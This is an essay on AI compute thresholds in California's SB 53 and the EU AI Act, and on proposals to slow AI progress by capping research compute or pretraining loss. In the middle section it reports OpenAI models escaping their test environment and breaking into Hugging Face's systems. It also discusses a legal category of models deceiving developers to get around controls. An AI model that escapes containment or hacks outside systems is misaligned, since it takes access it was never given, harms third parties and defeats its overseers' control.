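SB 53 counts all operations equally, regardless of how precise the numbers are. Chips can calculate faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers could therefore roughly double its operation count in the same training time on the same chips, without necessarily getting a better model. This matters little for a model far from the threshold, but a factor of two is enough to decide many cases near it.

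### How efficiency changes the meaning of a threshold

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a model trained this year with 10^26 FLOP by using about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP next year, or about 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The compute needed for the same capability would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. Epoch AI's range runs from 2-fold a year, at which this would take more than three years, to 50-fold a year, at which it would take about seven months.

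Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. At the sixfold rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that month would take only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Developers without the latest methods would need more, since companies don't share all their improvements.

A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should therefore fall every year. But officials who want to cover only the companies at the frontier should raise the threshold as the leading companies' training runs grow, because companies behind the frontier will otherwise cross it too. For example, a company that starts with a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) and uses four times as much compute every year will pass 10^25 after ten months and 10^26 after two and a half years, even if it never catches up with its rivals.

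SB 53 aims to address catastrophic risk without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though its preamble acknowledges that those companies' models may eventually need separate legislation. A single fixed compute threshold can't serve both aims for long. The state's yearly review is supposed to keep the definition on "the frontier," but the reviewers can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without new legislation.

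### What researchers have argued

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the main case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve attention, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They conceded that it was an imperfect proxy for risk, and so should never determine by itself what a developer must do to make a model safe. Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would lead to a notification and then to tests, whose results would determine any further requirements. They also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

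In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, an AI company with much less compute than the frontier companies. Her main point was that nobody can predict well which abilities appear at which scale, so there is no good reason to think that risk changes at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. She also pointed out that developers can improve a model after training with little extra compute, for example by letting it use tools or think for longer before it answers.

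One of her examples was that Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The comparison is slightly misleading about compute, because Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × rule, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. The newer model therefore used only about five times less compute, although it had 22 times fewer parameters. That is still a large change for seven months, and it supports her claim that a fixed number goes out of date quickly.

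Hooker suggested compute thresholds that change as the field advances, for instance by covering a top percentile of recent models, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A percentile threshold would adjust automatically, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law would apply to them, because that would depend on what their competitors trained. This kind of threshold would also exempt most models every year, even if most models became dangerous.

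Hooker, Heim and Koessler therefore all regard compute as an imperfect proxy that needs updating and should be used alongside other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and SB 53 drew on, took a similar position, calling compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but better in combination with other measures. Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler about how serious a threshold's errors will be before someone corrects it. Heim and Koessler's case depends on governments updating thresholds and treating them as a first step. Hooker's objections are strongest against a government that sets a threshold and doesn't update it.

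DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about a third as much compute as the European threshold and a thirtieth as much as California's, so neither threshold would have covered the model from which DeepSeek built R1. A filter for models near the frontier should probably have included V3, though this doesn't show that V3 was dangerous. In Europe, V3 could have been included only through the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

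### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily and had no duty to report it under SB 53. The incident nonetheless looked like the kind of event the law was meant to cover.

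Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a December post that the incident fell outside the law because the law relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI seemed to point to a different gap in August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

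The text of the law suggests a third explanation. SB 53 makes developers report only "critical safety incidents," and it defines four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
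- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

Press accounts of the July incident describe a break-in, with no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so the models' actions were of a kind the law covers, but they did too little harm to trigger it. The fourth kind of incident is the closest match, since the models got past OpenAI's controls, but the state would still have had to show that they had deceived OpenAI and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

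Internal use was probably not the reason, because SB 53's reporting duty applies to incidents involving a developer's frontier models, whether or not it has released them, and the state's reporting form has to ask whether the incident involved internal use. It is unclear whether the duty covers a model partway through training, because the law applies to models "trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished model may not have used that many yet. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the company also wanted the law to require monitoring of models during development, which SB 53 doesn't.

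McCandlish could still be partly right. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so if the OpenAI models were below that threshold, the law would not have required a report, however serious the incident was. But he also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published these models' compute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's "reporting threshold," which could refer to compute or to harm.

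The law's history gives another reason to blame the definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen SB 1047. That bill had the same 10^26 threshold, so on compute alone it would have missed the same models, but it defined incidents more broadly. It would have required reports of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt.

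The definition was enough to exclude the incident from SB 53, and the compute threshold may also have excluded it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough by itself to bring the incident under the law. OpenAI's proposed wording would have helped more because it covers conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information, without requiring an injury.

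Europe had a lower compute threshold. The incident was also reportable under the EU AI Act, and OpenAI told European regulators about it, according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Compute mattered there because the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models with systemic risk. Herbosch warns, however, that future incidents may not be reportable.

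California had other ways to act. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. Two days later, a state review recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The wider reporting would address the gap that the July incident exposed.

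### Claude models below the threshold

Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that it had trained some Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models had used. McCandlish admitted that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue was too important to stay quiet about.

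The figure is comparable with the threshold in California's SB 53. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. In the same discussion, the user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that they could well be above 10^26, and guessed that several versions of the smaller Opus were below it. If he's right about the largest models, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish its safety plan. But it wouldn't have to publish a report when it releases a model below the threshold, or tell the state about an incident involving one.

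Anthropic publishes long reports on its models, so the public has probably lost little information about Claude. The disclosure matters more as evidence about other developers. If one company can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, so can a more secretive one, and SB 53 was meant to make disclosure compulsory for such companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policies. If the threshold is too high, the law fails at this because nobody finds out what happened with the models it missed.

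McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less accurately than people had assumed, since many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concluded that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, as AI takes over more of the work of finding algorithms. He therefore wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. He still called compute an important foundation of AI development.

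### The case for 10^25, and against it

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the change could affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The reasoning is that less efficient companies' best models are already above 10^26, so lowering the threshold changes nothing for them. This makes the proposal look less like an attempt to burden competitors, but it could still be one, since smaller companies could find the same duties much harder to meet.

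In October, David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used the 10^25 FLOP threshold. He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November, he said the threshold was about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models and could favor well-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

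Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure undermined the factor of 100. The very largest models may be near 10^27 FLOP, but most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 and may not have exceeded 10^25. Raising the threshold 100-fold, to 10^27, would exclude nearly every model Anthropic sells.

Sacks's worry about costs is more serious. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours and costs about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. A successful startup can raise $14 million, and the price will fall as chips improve. So a fixed threshold of 10^25 would gradually cover more small companies, as he says, while the best models trained with any given amount of compute keep getting more capable. A revenue test can deal with this. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and could leave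 the others with little more than a report at release.

The right threshold therefore depends on what the law demands. SB 53's duties are light, so a threshold of 10^25 is fairly easy to justify. It is harder to justify for AB 1, a bill introduced in California on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, describes it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25, stronger enforcement and evaluators who work inside the companies. Hosting evaluators is a much greater burden than writing a report, so wrongly covering a harmless model would be a worse mistake. Missing a dangerous model would also be worse, since the evaluators might have caught the problem.

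Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, so California's choice could have no effect during that time.

### Other ways to choose what to regulate

Legislators could base a rule on the developer's size instead of on the model. Revenue is easy to check, and a company can't reduce it by training more efficiently. But a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers would have no revenue, while a large retailer that trains a modest model would have plenty. Size is therefore a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, though it works well for deciding which developers can afford to comply.

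Spending on research and development is a closer measure than training compute because it includes experiments. SB 27, another California bill from December, uses both measures. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Both staff pay and compute count towards the $1 billion, so a company can't stay under the threshold by hiring people instead of buying chips. But $1 billion is a very high threshold for an efficient competitor. If the compute for developing DeepSeek-V3 cost $25 million to $45 million, as the earlier estimate suggests, the company could have developed it many times over without reaching $1 billion.

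A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several tests: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, more than 500 AI staff, or a model above 10^26 FLOP. It also requires that the developer's systems reach a certain level of capability. Using many tests makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by staying below one number, but also harder for it to know whether the law applies. Some of the tests, such as valuation, can change suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

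Testing capabilities directly comes closest to measuring what regulators care about. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December that would create a federal regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. But test results arrive late. The July incident happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the models. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a model that fails a task today may manage it next month with better tools.

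A law that requires tests must also specify which models need them. It could set a low compute threshold for inexpensive duties, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests, and base the more expensive duties on the test results. If the threshold wrongly covered a small developer's model, the developer would usually pay only for the tests. The threshold could also fall as methods improve without automatically placing the heaviest duties on more companies. Heim and Koessler recommended much the same sequence in 2024, but SB 53 omits the testing step for smaller developers, since it requires safety assessments only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

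## Proposals to slow AI by limiting research compute

In the autumn of 2026, people inside and outside the frontier companies proposed ways to slow the development of the most capable models. One proposal would limit the share of its compute that a company may use for research. It assumes that companies need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to train models, which is a stronger assumption than legal thresholds rely on. A strict limit would probably slow progress substantially, but estimates of how much vary widely. Because the limit is a share, the amount of compute allowed for research would grow with a company's total, so the limit would mostly delay progress.

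### Why experiments matter

A limit on final training runs leaves companies free to look for better methods, which can improve their models without larger runs. A limit on research compute might slow that search, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper on enforcing such limits, cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, so finding the good ones takes larger experiments.

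A technique can also show little benefit in small experiments but prove valuable in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became crucial for large models. A company limited to small experiments might have dropped it.

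Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute growth, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their experiments support this only in part, because they measured how much known methods help at different scales, not how many experiments it took to find those methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established."

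### Dean and Larsen's plan

The most detailed proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It calls for AI companies to log every job that runs on their chips, including who started it, what kind of chip it used and for how long. Each company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

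In their example, a company starts by using 66% of its compute to make its models more capable: 64% for research and development, and 2% for answering customers when it later uses those answers as training data. After the change, that total falls to 20%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Because the company still uses its chips and can earn money from them, this plan should be easier to accept than one that switches chips off.

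The actual proposal is stricter than the example. In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

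Arithmetic gives a similar figure. Going from 66% to 15% of total compute cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, its capabilities compute will return to its previous level after about 13 months without breaking the cap. A percentage cap is therefore more like a one-time delay than a permanent slowdown. The percentage would have to keep falling to hold capabilities compute constant.

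Anthropic has already voluntarily published some of this information in a snapshot of three internal measures: the share of its AI research that AI does, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It plans to have evaluators from several independent organizations monitor such figures, and it expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. The snapshot gives the public a baseline, but checking compliance with a cap would require regular reports that use the same categories.

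### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. They would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. For example, a company might train a model to find mistakes in computer code so that it can check the work of the company's other AI systems, but the same training would probably make the model a better programmer.

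Under their broad definition, this project would compete with the company's next frontier model for the same 15%, and some useful safety research would probably lose that competition. A narrower definition would protect that research but also give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

To discourage mislabeling, each report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category actually went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

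Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at around 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which would weaken the cap but not make it pointless.

Companies could also keep research out of their own records by paying someone else to run it. Dean and Larsen list external compute and misclassified projects among the loopholes that worry them most. They want companies to report through a channel with penalties for false statements, first the safety plans that SB 53 requires and later financial disclosures.

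### How much a cut would slow progress

Greenblatt's model, which the earlier sections used for Anthropic and for Chinese laboratories, gives a rough answer:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

An increase of 1% in research compute makes software progress about 0.45% faster. "Labor" includes the contribution of AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold increase means that AI helps a company as much as if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour that passed. If labor quadruples and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. If labor stays the same and the share of compute for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, the speed falls to:

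(20 / 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

Cutting research compute by 70% would leave progress at 58% of its previous speed. Capping research at 15% of compute would leave it at about 51%. If labor quadrupled while research's share of compute fell to 20%, progress would still be about 25% faster than before. A cap could therefore make a company slower than it would otherwise have been, even as outsiders saw it speed up.

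But labor probably wouldn't stay the same under a cap. AI agents that do research run on chips, and Dean and Larsen count that use towards the limit. If agents did all of the research and the company cut their compute by the same proportion as its experiments, labor and experiments would both fall to 30% of their former level, and so would the speed of progress. At a company that still relies mostly on people, the speed would fall to nearer 58%.

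A cap could also slow progress less than the model predicts, because a company would cancel its least promising experiments first. The model covers only software progress, but the company would also have to use its capped compute for final training runs.

### Whether more labor can replace compute

Greenblatt's exponents reflect an assumption that labor and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. With fewer chips, good researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But more thinking can't replace a large-scale test if ideas eventually have to pass one.

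The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, and the scarcer one limits progress. At 1, the result is Greenblatt's formula. Above 1, they replace each other easily. The table gives compute the same initial weight (0.45) in every row and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 4 times the labor | Speed with compute share cut from 66% to 20% |
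|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 49% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 2.1 times | 58% |
| 2.58 | 2.5 times | 65% |

Even in the last row, the cut removes about a third of the speed. The rows differ much more in how easily a company could make up the loss by adding labor. Restoring the original pace would take 1.8 times as much labor with an elasticity of 2.58 and 2.7 times as much with Greenblatt's formula. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor would be enough.

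The figure of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more research compute per employee that compute and staff appeared to replace each other easily.

But the AI models also grew, so an experiment near the size of a frontier model needed more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version of their economic model, in which researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

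Their data can't show which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Figures that Denain and Wu later collected suggest the true ratio may have been very different. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

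*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, another 2025 paper, models algorithmic progress as depending only on experimental compute, not on labor. It presents this as a plausible simplification, not a finding. An argument that uses such a model to show that a compute cap would slow AI therefore largely assumes its conclusion.

The need for a cap also depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. If labor can't replace experiments, a cap would be most effective, but its supporters would also have the least reason to worry, because a shortage of compute would hold back an intelligence explosion anyway. If labor can replace experiments, millions of AI researchers might speed up progress on a fixed number of chips, and a cap would restrain them less.

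*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated how close AI was to speeding up its own development without growth in compute or human labor. In the paper's model, this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% and rising. If that's right, faster progress still depended on adding compute or people when the paper was published in September. New evidence about how much AI was contributing came out in November.

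### What sped up Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed outside look at how much AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, compute and staffing data, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

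The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

Few forecasters had expected a change this large so soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In a small pilot survey METR ran in 2025, the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling makes those forecasts look cautious, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

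Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Capabilities depend on both methods and training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important, labor has to rise by roughly the square of the acceleration in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of that acceleration, Cotra estimates that labor has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9. She then raises her guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

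Tadepalli replies to METR that research compute deserves part of the credit, since ruling out training compute does not rule out research compute. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic would increase research compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. Under Greenblatt's exponents, 55% of the acceleration then comes from labor and 45% from compute. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44% for AI.

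Tadepalli and METR may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, most of the acceleration might not have happened without AI, and 80% could be a fair answer. But someone considering a cap needs to know how much progress would have sped up if AI had improved without matching growth in research compute. Suppose the doubling came entirely from better software, with labor and research compute each rising 2.8-fold. If only labor had risen, software progress would have been about 1.75 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Assuming efficiency had been growing sixfold a year and training compute fourfold, overall progress would then have sped up by about 40% instead of 100%.

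This is why Tadepalli thinks his result favors rules that restrict research compute. The argument is sound given its assumptions, but it infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of measuring it. If chips were scarce or Anthropic needed them for customers, it may have added fewer for research than the model suggests. In that case AI deserves more of the credit. Regular disclosures of compute use would help settle this.

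AI assistance may not be the main cause of the doubling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's began to do so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the doubling is weak evidence about how AI assistance or research compute affects progress in general. METR saw confidential evidence that might rule out this explanation, but the public can't check whether it does.

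### Projects too small to find

A cap on known companies does nothing about a laboratory that hides its chips. This problem looked more urgent after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The LessWrong discussion that backslashN started raised a concern about Plan A, one of the longer-term agreements that Dean and Larsen suggest could follow their cap. Plan A would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them for dangerous models. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller clusters might be enough to build dangerous models.

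At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Those chips would draw up to 7 megawatts, very little for a new AI data center. If algorithms became six times as efficient, about 1,700 chips could produce an equally good model in the same time. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, warns that controls based on compute would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

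One reply is that the models people most want to control may need more than 10^26 FLOP. In the same discussion, Vladimir_Nesov guesses, as an outsider, that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that an equally capable model would take around 10^26 with methods developed since then. At recent rates of progress, the difference would provide at most another year or two.

A cap on research compute would also make hidden projects get easier more slowly, because algorithms would improve more slowly. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing sixfold a year and a cap reduced software progress everywhere to 58% of that speed, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 26 months to fall tenfold, instead of 15. A hidden laboratory would also need compute for its own experiments, unless it could copy other people's results. This is an argument against Plan A's publication of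 new algorithms, which would save a hidden project most of the work.

Neither reply makes a cap permanent. Another participant in the discussion concluded, more modestly, that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause can't last as long. This is a smaller problem for a plan meant to gain a year than for one meant to hold for decades.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes limiting the result of research instead of its inputs. He argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

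This limit wouldn't require anyone to know whether progress comes from compute or algorithms. A company that reached it with 10^25 FLOP would have to stop at the same point as one that needed 10^27. That is an advantage now because OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster than growth in compute would normally explain, according to Cotra and Denain.

However, a limit on loss would be easier to evade. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice this, but a company could make subtler changes to its training data or to the way its models split text into tokens.

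A loss limit also allows researchers to keep finding better methods that the company doesn't yet use. If the company later abandoned the limit, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that capping research compute has a similar weakness, because a company could move its chips back to capabilities research. They still support a loss limit as one part of a larger agreement, preferably alongside limits on algorithmic research.

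Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss, partly because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

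Kaplan worries more about how companies would respond. As Lorica reports, a limit on pretraining would give them a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues think a company could plausibly build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone. Dean and Larsen's cap would at least slow that work, because the compute for it would count as capabilities research.
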